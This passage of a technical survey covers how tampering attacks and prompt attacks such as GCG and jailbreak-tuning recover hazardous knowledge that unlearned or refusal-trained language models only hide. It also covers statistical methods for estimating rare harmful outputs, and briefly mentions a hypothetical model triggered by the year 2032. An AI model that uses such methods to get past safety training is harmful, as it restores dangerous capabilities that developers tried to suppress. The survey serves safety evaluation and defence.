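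The inequality is correct, but its right side is a maximum over $S$, and a gradient search returns only the most harmful activation it reached, which may score far below that maximum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search might stop at 0.2 when the maximum is 0.9 and the worst prompt scores 0.6. Neither the search result nor the worst prompt can score above the maximum, but either could score higher than the other. Activations are easier to search than text, but this search can also get stuck.

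Choosing $S$ is also difficult. Testers usually start from the activations of ordinary prompts and allow any change up to a certain size. If the limit is small, the set may leave out the activations of unusual prompts, such as the strings that GCG finds. If it is large, the set will probably contain failures that no prompt can reach. For example, removing the refusal direction from Llama 2's activations led to far more harmful answers than any prompt that Cakar and colleagues found. A set large enough to include the altered activations can't be used to prove that model safe, even if no prompt could produce them.

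The argument doesn't apply to changes to the weights. Fine-tuning changes both the activations a model computes from a prompt and the answer it computes from given activations, so the fine-tuned model's failures may not correspond to anything in the original model.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) relies on a more modest argument from engineering. Engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than those they expect. Similarly, a model that withstands changes to its weights and activations should be likely to withstand prompts, which give an attacker less control. Che and colleagues tested whether this is true.

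### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives a score of about 25%.

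Some of the methods target the model's outputs. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to predict unwanted text worse and other text better. Other methods target the model's activations on unwanted text. RMU disturbs these activations, and representation rerouting turns them at right angles to their original direction. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and trains the model to resist that fine-tuning.

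Each version then faced 11 attacks. Five used prompts: two searches guided by gradients (one of them GCG), one guided by how probable the model finds the text, one in which another language model proposed prompts, and one prompt written by hand. The other six were tampering attacks, meaning tests that change a model's weights or activations instead of its prompt:

- adding an optimised change to the encoding of the prompt's tokens
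- adding an optimised change to the activations at layer 5
- pruning, which deletes the 15% of weights that matter least
- fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Every attack had to work for any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The tampering attacks also needed fewer runs of the model than GCG, which took between 5,120 and 25,600. The two optimised changes took 600 runs each, and fine-tuning took at most 16 by the paper's count.

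To compare the methods, Che and colleagues combined the loss of unwanted knowledge with the loss of general ability. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one, the score is

$$\frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W(\text{guessing})}$$

Representation rerouting lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 44 points and general ability by only one, which gives $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45$, or 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy by almost as much, 42 points, but general ability fell by 38, so its score is 0.09. The table shows the best version from each method:

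| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
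| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

A tester who had used only prompts would have concluded that most of these methods worked. The best prompt attack raised accuracy by one or two points on five of the eight models and by no more than 14 points on any of them. Tampering brought accuracy back to between 57% and 71% on seven of the eight. The exception was the TAR model, which often couldn't write fluent text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient-difference model wrote about as badly and still recovered to 67%.

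### What tampering predicts about prompts

Che and colleagues first asked whether the 11 attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, with one row per model and one column per attack. Then they subtracted each column's average, gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores, and applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few combinations of columns that reproduce most of the table. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation, so three numbers can summarise a model's results under all 11 attacks fairly well.

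This suggests that the attacks share mechanisms, but the figure partly reflects the choice of attacks and models. The success rates of the five prompt attacks were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so together they provide little more information than one would. Most of the 65 models were also successive versions from the same eight training runs.

The two strongest tampering attacks, fine-tuning with LoRA and fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers, gave a useful cautious estimate of what prompts can do. The better of the two did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied a prompt attack whose details only its staff knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

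The milder attacks were more useful for predicting which models were more vulnerable. Results from pruning, harmless fine-tuning and the two optimised changes all correlated positively with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's attack, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still showed a clear one.

The strongest attacks can be useful as a cautious estimate even if they rank models incorrectly, as they do in the table. Tampering recovered more from representation rerouting than from RMU (66% against 57%), but prompts recovered less (28% against 34%).

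Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering results improve predictions based on prompt attacks. They fitted a linear formula to predict the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks, then checked it on models from an unlearning method they hadn't used to fit it. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success was $r = 0.77$ using only prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

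Part of this gain may come from having more predictors to choose from. Che and colleagues held out one of six prompt attacks at a time and reported the best combination of four predictors. The remaining five prompt attacks allow only 5 such combinations, but adding the six tampering attacks allows 330, and the best of 330 will tend to look better even if the tampering attacks are uninformative. However, Che and colleagues argue that their test understates the value of tampering, because the prompt attacks resemble one another more than a truly new attack would resemble them. Tampering results consistently improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, but not of the average one.

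### Why 64 out of 65 is not a bound

A bound would have to hold for every prompt, including those nobody has tried. The 64 successes compare fine-tuning with the best of five prompt attacks, which is only a lower estimate of what prompts can do. For example, fine-tuning might recover 60% of the answers when known prompts recover 30%, but an unknown prompt could recover 65%.

Better prompt attacks reduced the margin. The Institute's attack raised the number of exceptions from one to five. On the original model, which is not among the 65, the best prompt attack reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The gap is small, and this model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, but the result shows that tampering does not always outperform prompting.

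The evidence is also weaker than the number 65 suggests, because the models come from only eight unlearning methods. Even if the eight were a random sample of such methods and fine-tuning had come out ahead on all of them, up to about 31% of methods could still be exceptions. All the models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently.

The relation also may not carry over to a different test. The models' scores on the Institute's own hazardous biology questions correlated with their WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues controlled for this correlation, success in tampering on WMDP-Bio did little to predict a model's results on the Institute's questions.

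For models trained to refuse, the evidence is even weaker. Che and colleagues ran similar experiments on nine published variants of the same Llama model, eight of which refuse harmful requests and one of which complies with everything. They found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of prompt attacks, and nine models would be too few to establish one. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models, but it generally did no better than Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its prompts over several turns. The tampered models answered only single prompts, so the tampering tests did not cover what an attacker could do in a longer conversation.

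The gap between tampering and prompting can also be too wide to be informative. For seven of the eight unlearning methods, tampering recovered between 23 and 40 points more than the best prompt. A developer who sees 66% after fine-tuning can't infer whether prompts will reach 28% or 60%. A low figure after fine-tuning would be more reassuring, but in these tests only TAR achieved that, and its model was hardly usable.

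### Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning can recover an answer the model still had or teach the model the answer again. The same ambiguity arose with vectors and learned words in image models. A tester learns something about prompts to the original model only if the model still had the answer. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used the hazardous biology papers whose contents the unlearning was meant to remove, so they could have taught the model some of the answers.

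Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, let $\theta$ be the trained weights, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

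$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no clue to the other. In other words, the unlearned weights would look the same on average if the true answer had been 1949.

The information left in a model's weights after unlearning can't be measured directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They split a set of unlearned facts that give no clues to one another into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$, then fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so a correct answer about $V$ must come from information that was still in the weights. Training on $T$ can help only by undoing a general suppression of such facts.

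They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. For each set of facts they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. To avoid mistaking a change of format for forgetting, the unlearning used ordinary sentences and the retraining used multiple-choice questions. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

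For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities. This ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 53%, which keeps roughly four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there. With RMU, even much stronger unlearning that ruined the model's other knowledge didn't prevent the recovery.

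Deeb and Roger used random birthdays for their control. They invented the people and dates, so no model could know them beforehand. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on $V$ after retraining on $T$, so learning the birthdays in $T$ taught it almost nothing about those in $V$. Next they taught a model all the birthdays, made it unlearn them and retrained it on $T$. When the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, which means accuracy was not much above the control's. With RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

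Unlearning therefore worked better on facts the model had learned recently in a separate round of fine-tuning than on facts from its original training. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts. These are convenient for this kind of control, but they may make a method look more thorough than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model. To test how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught the birthdays to only the first half of the layers, then froze that half and trained the other half to withhold some birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. The test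 can therefore find selectively hidden facts, at least in this artificial case.

Che and colleagues' smallest fine-tuning attack also suggests hidden knowledge. They trained each model for a single step on 64 excerpts from harmless biology papers, which raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small update on other material could hardly have taught the model so many specific answers. However, they did not test a model that had never learned the hazardous biology, so they could not measure how much fine-tuning alone would teach.

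Prompts can recover hidden facts as well. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which reworded questions and strategic prompts brought back facts that standard tests had suggested were gone. The researchers succeeded in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Although that maximum isn't typical, it shows that an attacker doesn't always need the weights.

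### How unlearned models hide an answer

Retraining shows that knowledge has survived but not what was keeping the model from using it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked for the mechanism in individual neurons. A neuron in an MLP module has a strength $a_i$, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector $w_i$. The module adds up the neurons' contributions:

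$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of published models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge with those of the original model. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a study that tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model without the knowledge would also rank some right answers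 first, by luck or from general knowledge, but probably not most of them.

The study found two ways of hiding. In the first, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal calculations. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to work this way. In the second, the model appears to reach the answer partway through its layers and then suppress it near the output. Gradient ascent, TAR and two other methods did this by strengthening neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, but by several hundred for TAR.

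Both kinds of interference could be partly undone. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. In models trained with two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the activations shifted in one common direction whenever the model processed a cybersecurity question. Removing this direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

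This is good evidence that the answers were still in the weights, because removing a single direction, the same for every question, can't supply hundreds of different answers. Removing a direction is more convincing in this respect than adding a vector from the original model, which might itself supply the missing content.

The unlearning mechanism may also affect which prompts can recover the knowledge. If unlearning depends on a trigger, a question that the model doesn't recognise as cybersecurity could leave the knowledge accessible. If the model suppresses the answer at the output, asking for the answer in a different form might be more effective. The reported results don't test either possibility with prompts.

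### Refusal training under the same pressure

The 65 models had gone through unlearning, which is supposed to remove knowledge. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so tampering should defeat it at least as easily. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Most of its nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful or harmless examples, and one changed internal representations.

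They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. This matters because a poorly chosen learning rate can make a defence seem strong. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but that the best defences withstand only several hundred when other researchers test them.

StrongREJECT, a grading program, scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. Hossain and colleagues counted a tampered model only if it lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some models scored as harmful even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their help dangerous.

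Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Choosing the highest score from so many runs inflates the result somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. The most effective attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that use the same tricks as adversarial prompts.

This directly measures risk for models with downloadable weights, but it is much weaker evidence about a hosted model. If tampering defeats every model, its success doesn't show which ones resist prompt attacks. Hossain and colleagues also calculate the average over several attacks, which may distinguish the models better, but the benchmark compares tampered models with one another and not with the results of prompt attacks.

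### Training against changed activations

Latent adversarial training is a defence built on the idea of a larger set of activations. Adversarial training on prompts may not protect a model against other kinds of prompt. Latent adversarial training looks for harmful changes to the activations instead. If $h$ is the activation for a training example, $\delta$ a change to it, $\epsilon$ the largest change allowed and $L_\theta$ a loss that is high when the model misbehaves, the objective is

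$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_\theta(h + \delta)$$

Each training step first finds a harmful $\delta$ and then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it, as in RACE, the eraser that searches for changes to a prompt's encoding. One change to the activations can stand in for many prompts, so the model may learn to resist attacks that its developers never tried. Che and colleagues cite three papers from 2024 in which this kind of training improved defences against types of attack not used in the training.

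The inner search has the same limits as a tester's search. It finds a bad change of the allowed size or smaller, but not necessarily the worst one, and a prompt may move the activations further than $\epsilon$. A model can therefore do well on the training objective and still fail on a prompt.

In Che and colleagues' comparison, adding latent adversarial training to RMU brought no clear benefit. The model with both answered 32% of the hazardous questions correctly before any attack, 39% under the best prompt attack and 64% under the best tampering attack. The figures for RMU alone were 26%, 34% and 57%. Prompt attacks raised accuracy by 7 points with the extra training and 8 without it, and tampering raised it by 32 and 31, so the model with the extra training did worse under attack mainly because its accuracy was already higher. It did slightly better on two of the three tests of general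 ability. The table shows only one model for each method, and other settings might have given a better result.

Latent adversarial training has a better reputation for refusal. Che and colleagues describe a Llama model trained this way as one of the two best open models at resisting adversarial prompts. But tampering could still make it, and every other safety-trained model they tested, comply with harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues tested five specially defended variants of Llama 3 8B, including one with latent adversarial training, and it too scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Most of their attacks changed the weights, whereas latent adversarial training protects against changes to the activations of a model with fixed weights.

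## Estimating how often a model gives a rare harmful answer

Changing a model's weights or activations can show that it still has a suppressed ability, but not how often the unchanged model will use it. Developers of widely used models need to know that rate even when it is tiny. If a model answers a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will average one harmful answer a day and give at least one on 63% of days.

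### What ordinary sampling can establish

The simplest method is to put the same prompt to the model many times and count the harmful answers. If the true probability of a harmful answer is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

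Ten thousand answers without a failure give an upper limit of about 0.03% on the failure rate, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million answers without a failure. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 still leave a wide range of possible true rates, from about 0.05% to 0.18%. These limits apply only to the same prompt, or to new prompts from the same population, with the same settings and judge.

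Most safety tests sample one or a few answers per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 per prompt. The prompts were the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get past refusal, and an answer counted as harmful if the benchmark's grading program gave it at least 0.75 out of 1. The first column below is for greedy answers, where the model always picks the most probable token, and the second is for answers where it picks tokens at random in the usual way.

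| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A tester who looked only at greedy answers would have rated Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B equally safe.

The second column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was judged harmful, so it is not a failure rate. It is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the model never failed but the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 on average, 63% of the requests would still count. The actual judge must wrongly flag fewer of Olmo's answers than that, because it found nothing harmful for 82% of the requests. But it could make more mistakes on a model whose refusals are less clear.

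### Sampling from a steered copy

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from a copy of the model steered towards unsafe answers. For harmful requests, they partly remove the refusal direction from the copy's activations. The copy fails far more often than the original, so they correct the estimate for the difference.

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability of a harmful answer is

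$$P(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,h(y)$$

If $q(y \mid x)$ is the steered copy's probability of giving the same answer, multiplying and dividing each term by it changes nothing:

$$P(x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y)$$

This is now an average over the copy's answers, in which each harmful answer counts as $\pi/q$ instead of 1. The tester can estimate it from $k$ answers that the copy writes:

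$$\hat P(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

The ratio $\pi/q$ is the answer's weight. To calculate it, the tester runs both models on the finished answer, multiplies the token probabilities under each model, and takes the ratio of the two products. Statisticians call this method importance sampling and have long used it for rare events.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the copy does so half the time. If steering has made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, each has a weight of $0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002$. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy should be harmful, which gives an estimate of $250 \times 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001$, the original's correct rate. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Matching the precision of the 500 steered samples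 would take about five million samples from the original.

Weighting the answers also avoids a problem with tests such as SAE-Audit, where the added vector might itself have produced the behavior that reappeared. Here, steering affects only which answers the tester sees. The original model's probabilities determine how much each answer counts, so an answer that the original model would almost never give adds almost nothing to the estimate.

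### When the copy and the original differ too much

The method works only if the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the copy gives some of them a probability $q$ of zero, they never appear in the sample, and the estimate stays too low however many answers the tester draws. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so steering alone doesn't break this condition, but software that discards unlikely tokens can.

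A harmful answer that is possible but very rare in the copy causes a similar problem. The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y) - P(x)^2\right)$$

A term in this sum is large when the original gives a harmful answer much more often than the copy does. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful answer. The original gives the first kind with probability 0.00001 and the second with probability 0.00009, while the copy gives the first kind 49.9% of the time and the second only 0.1%. The weights are then about 0.00002 and 0.09. In 500 samples, there is a 61% chance that the second kind never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.00001, which is ten times too low. If the second kind appears once, the estimate is about 0.00019. The average over many runs is still correct, and the variance is about 12 times lower than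 with ordinary sampling. But a run that misses the second kind can still include about 250 harmful answers, so its estimate can look precise even though it is far too low.

Long answers make this worse, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% per token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

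Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original in two further ways. First, the steered copy writes only the first few tokens and the original writes the rest, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. This probably loses little, because safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens in the models that Qi and colleagues studied. Second, they mix the two models' probabilities for each token. If the original's share is $\alpha$, the mixture gives each token at least $\alpha$ times its original probability, so no token can multiply the weight by more than $1/\alpha$.

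In theory, the best copy would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal $P(x)$, and a single sample would be enough, but nobody can build such a copy without already knowing the answers. Angell and colleagues instead look for the steering strength, switching point and mixture that come closest to this ideal. They choose these settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for all of them.

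### How accurate the estimates are

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for ordinary questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. On these questions, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

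However, the comparison can't check the smallest estimates. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no failure in 10,000 ordinary samples, which is about how many it takes to see a failure with a probability of one in 10,000. Some of their published estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, are far too low to confirm with any practical number of ordinary samples. An estimate can come out this low because the copy rarely gives the answers that matter. The tests also covered only single questions to fairly small models that do not write out reasoning first. For a conversation with several turns, the weights of all the answers would have to be multiplied together, which would probably increase the variance.

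In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead take every sample from the original model. Their method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, by their activations early on and by a harmfulness score later. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number. Each group's total probability is divided equally among its members. At the end, the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers.

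Grouping by activations doesn't bias this estimate, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. For one story prompt, on which a small model wrote something toxic about once in 80,000 tries, the best grouping by activations needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the harmfulness score alone needed more than twice as many as ordinary sampling, probably because it's hard to predict how a story will end from its first words.

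Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 samples each. The errors are relative to the rate in 10,000 ordinary samples:

| Kind of request | Rate in ordinary samples | Error with reweighted samples | Error with grouped samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 30.9% | 13.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 43.8% | 15.8% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 128.8% | 25.6% |

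This is weak evidence against a well-steered copy. On the disinformation request, the altered model in Liu and colleagues' test gave harmful answers 2.34% of the time, less often than the original. The first two rates are also high enough to estimate with ordinary sampling. For a true rate of 2.59%, 1,024 ordinary samples have a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, close to the 0.52 points by which the grouped estimates varied.

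Another of their tests shows that reweighting can become inaccurate when the definition of harm widens. They estimated how often the small story model wrote something toxic, then reused the same samples with a lower threshold for "toxic", which raised the true rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%. The reweighted estimate was 3% off at first but 58% too low under the wider definition, while one version of the grouped estimate was 1% off. A copy that makes one kind of answer more common produces few examples of other kinds, so a developer using reweighting has to draw new samples after changing the definition of harm.

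Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate the rate by extrapolation, without using weights. They blend the scores that Qwen 3 4B and a copy without the refusal direction give to each possible next token, where $\alpha$ is the original model's share of the blend. As $\alpha$ rises, the blended model complies with harmful requests less often, and the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to blends that comply less than half the time and extend it to $\alpha = 1$, the original model.

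The test took requests that the model had not complied with in 100 tries and asked how well each method could separate those it complied with at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never complied with. Extending the line did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling in this test took all its answers from the copy, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the variance. The test also measured how well the method ranks requests, not how close its estimates are to the true rates. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold in other settings.

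### From one prompt to many

An estimate for one prompt may not hold when the same request is worded differently. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 rewordings of each of 309 of the requests. The rewordings were not designed to get past refusal. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% on Phi-4, and from 0.02% to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B.

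These are the highest of 25 estimates, and picking the highest favours those that are too high by chance. But ordinary sampling showed the same pattern. On 100 of the requests, with 100 samples per wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. The corresponding rates were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

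A developer therefore needs to know how risk varies over the prompts that users will send. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$. If $n$ new prompts come independently from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the highest risks among the other 70% fairly well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both parts, which makes prediction easier. Also, a share counted directly from a sample can't predict a risk higher than any in that sample.

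Predicting higher risks takes an assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, provides one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply it to $Q(n)$, the risk that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They assume that its logarithm follows a power law:

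$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-c}$$

They fit the constants $C$ and $c$ to the ten riskiest prompts in a test set. For example, if one prompt in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third for each further tenfold drop in frequency, one prompt in 10,000 has a risk above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a risk above 1.7%.

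Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence to save computation, although a model can give the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing that measure with their own estimates.

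According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), this kind of forecast tends to be too high, which is the safer error. It can be too low when the test set happens to miss a rare kind of prompt that often causes failures.

### Estimating over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem: estimating how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. The model always picks its most probable token, so only the input is random. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple sources of random tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, with about 4.3 billion runs per source and model, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

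The first method, importance sampling over inputs, samples inputs more often when they give the target token a high score, then reweights them. One version uses gradients to change an input token by token, much as GCG does to search for adversarial prompts. Almost any red-teaming method can be used this way, as long as the tester can calculate the weights.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need any input that produces the target token. Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final activation for each random input and split it into two parts, $a$ along one chosen direction and $b$ for the rest. They combined every $a$ with every $b$, which turned 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would make the model pick the target token. This treats the two parts as independent, but the calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated, which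 is a weaker condition.

Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of $2^{-256}$. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases.

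These estimates could also help train safer models. If an estimate changes smoothly with the weights, a developer can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from inputs that cause the failure. With activation extrapolation, the developer could lower the estimated probability of a failure without finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton therefore see minimising such estimates as a generalisation of adversarial training. This has not yet been shown experimentally, and training might make the estimate less accurate instead of making the failure rarer.

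### Rare events in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ranked the methods differently on the same models and inputs. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. This removed the zeros, but a tester who doesn't know the true probability can't make that adjustment. Activation extrapolation never returned zero but usually overestimated the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

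Parulekar and Liu's own method also works with activations, but it approaches the rare event in steps. Let $s$ be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so that the model picks the target when $s$ is above zero. With a series of rising thresholds $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K = 0$, and $L_0 = -\infty$, the probability is a product:

$$\Pr(s \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

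If one activation in ten passes each threshold, nine thresholds reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. At each threshold, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies at random so that they differ. The moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations of ordinary inputs.

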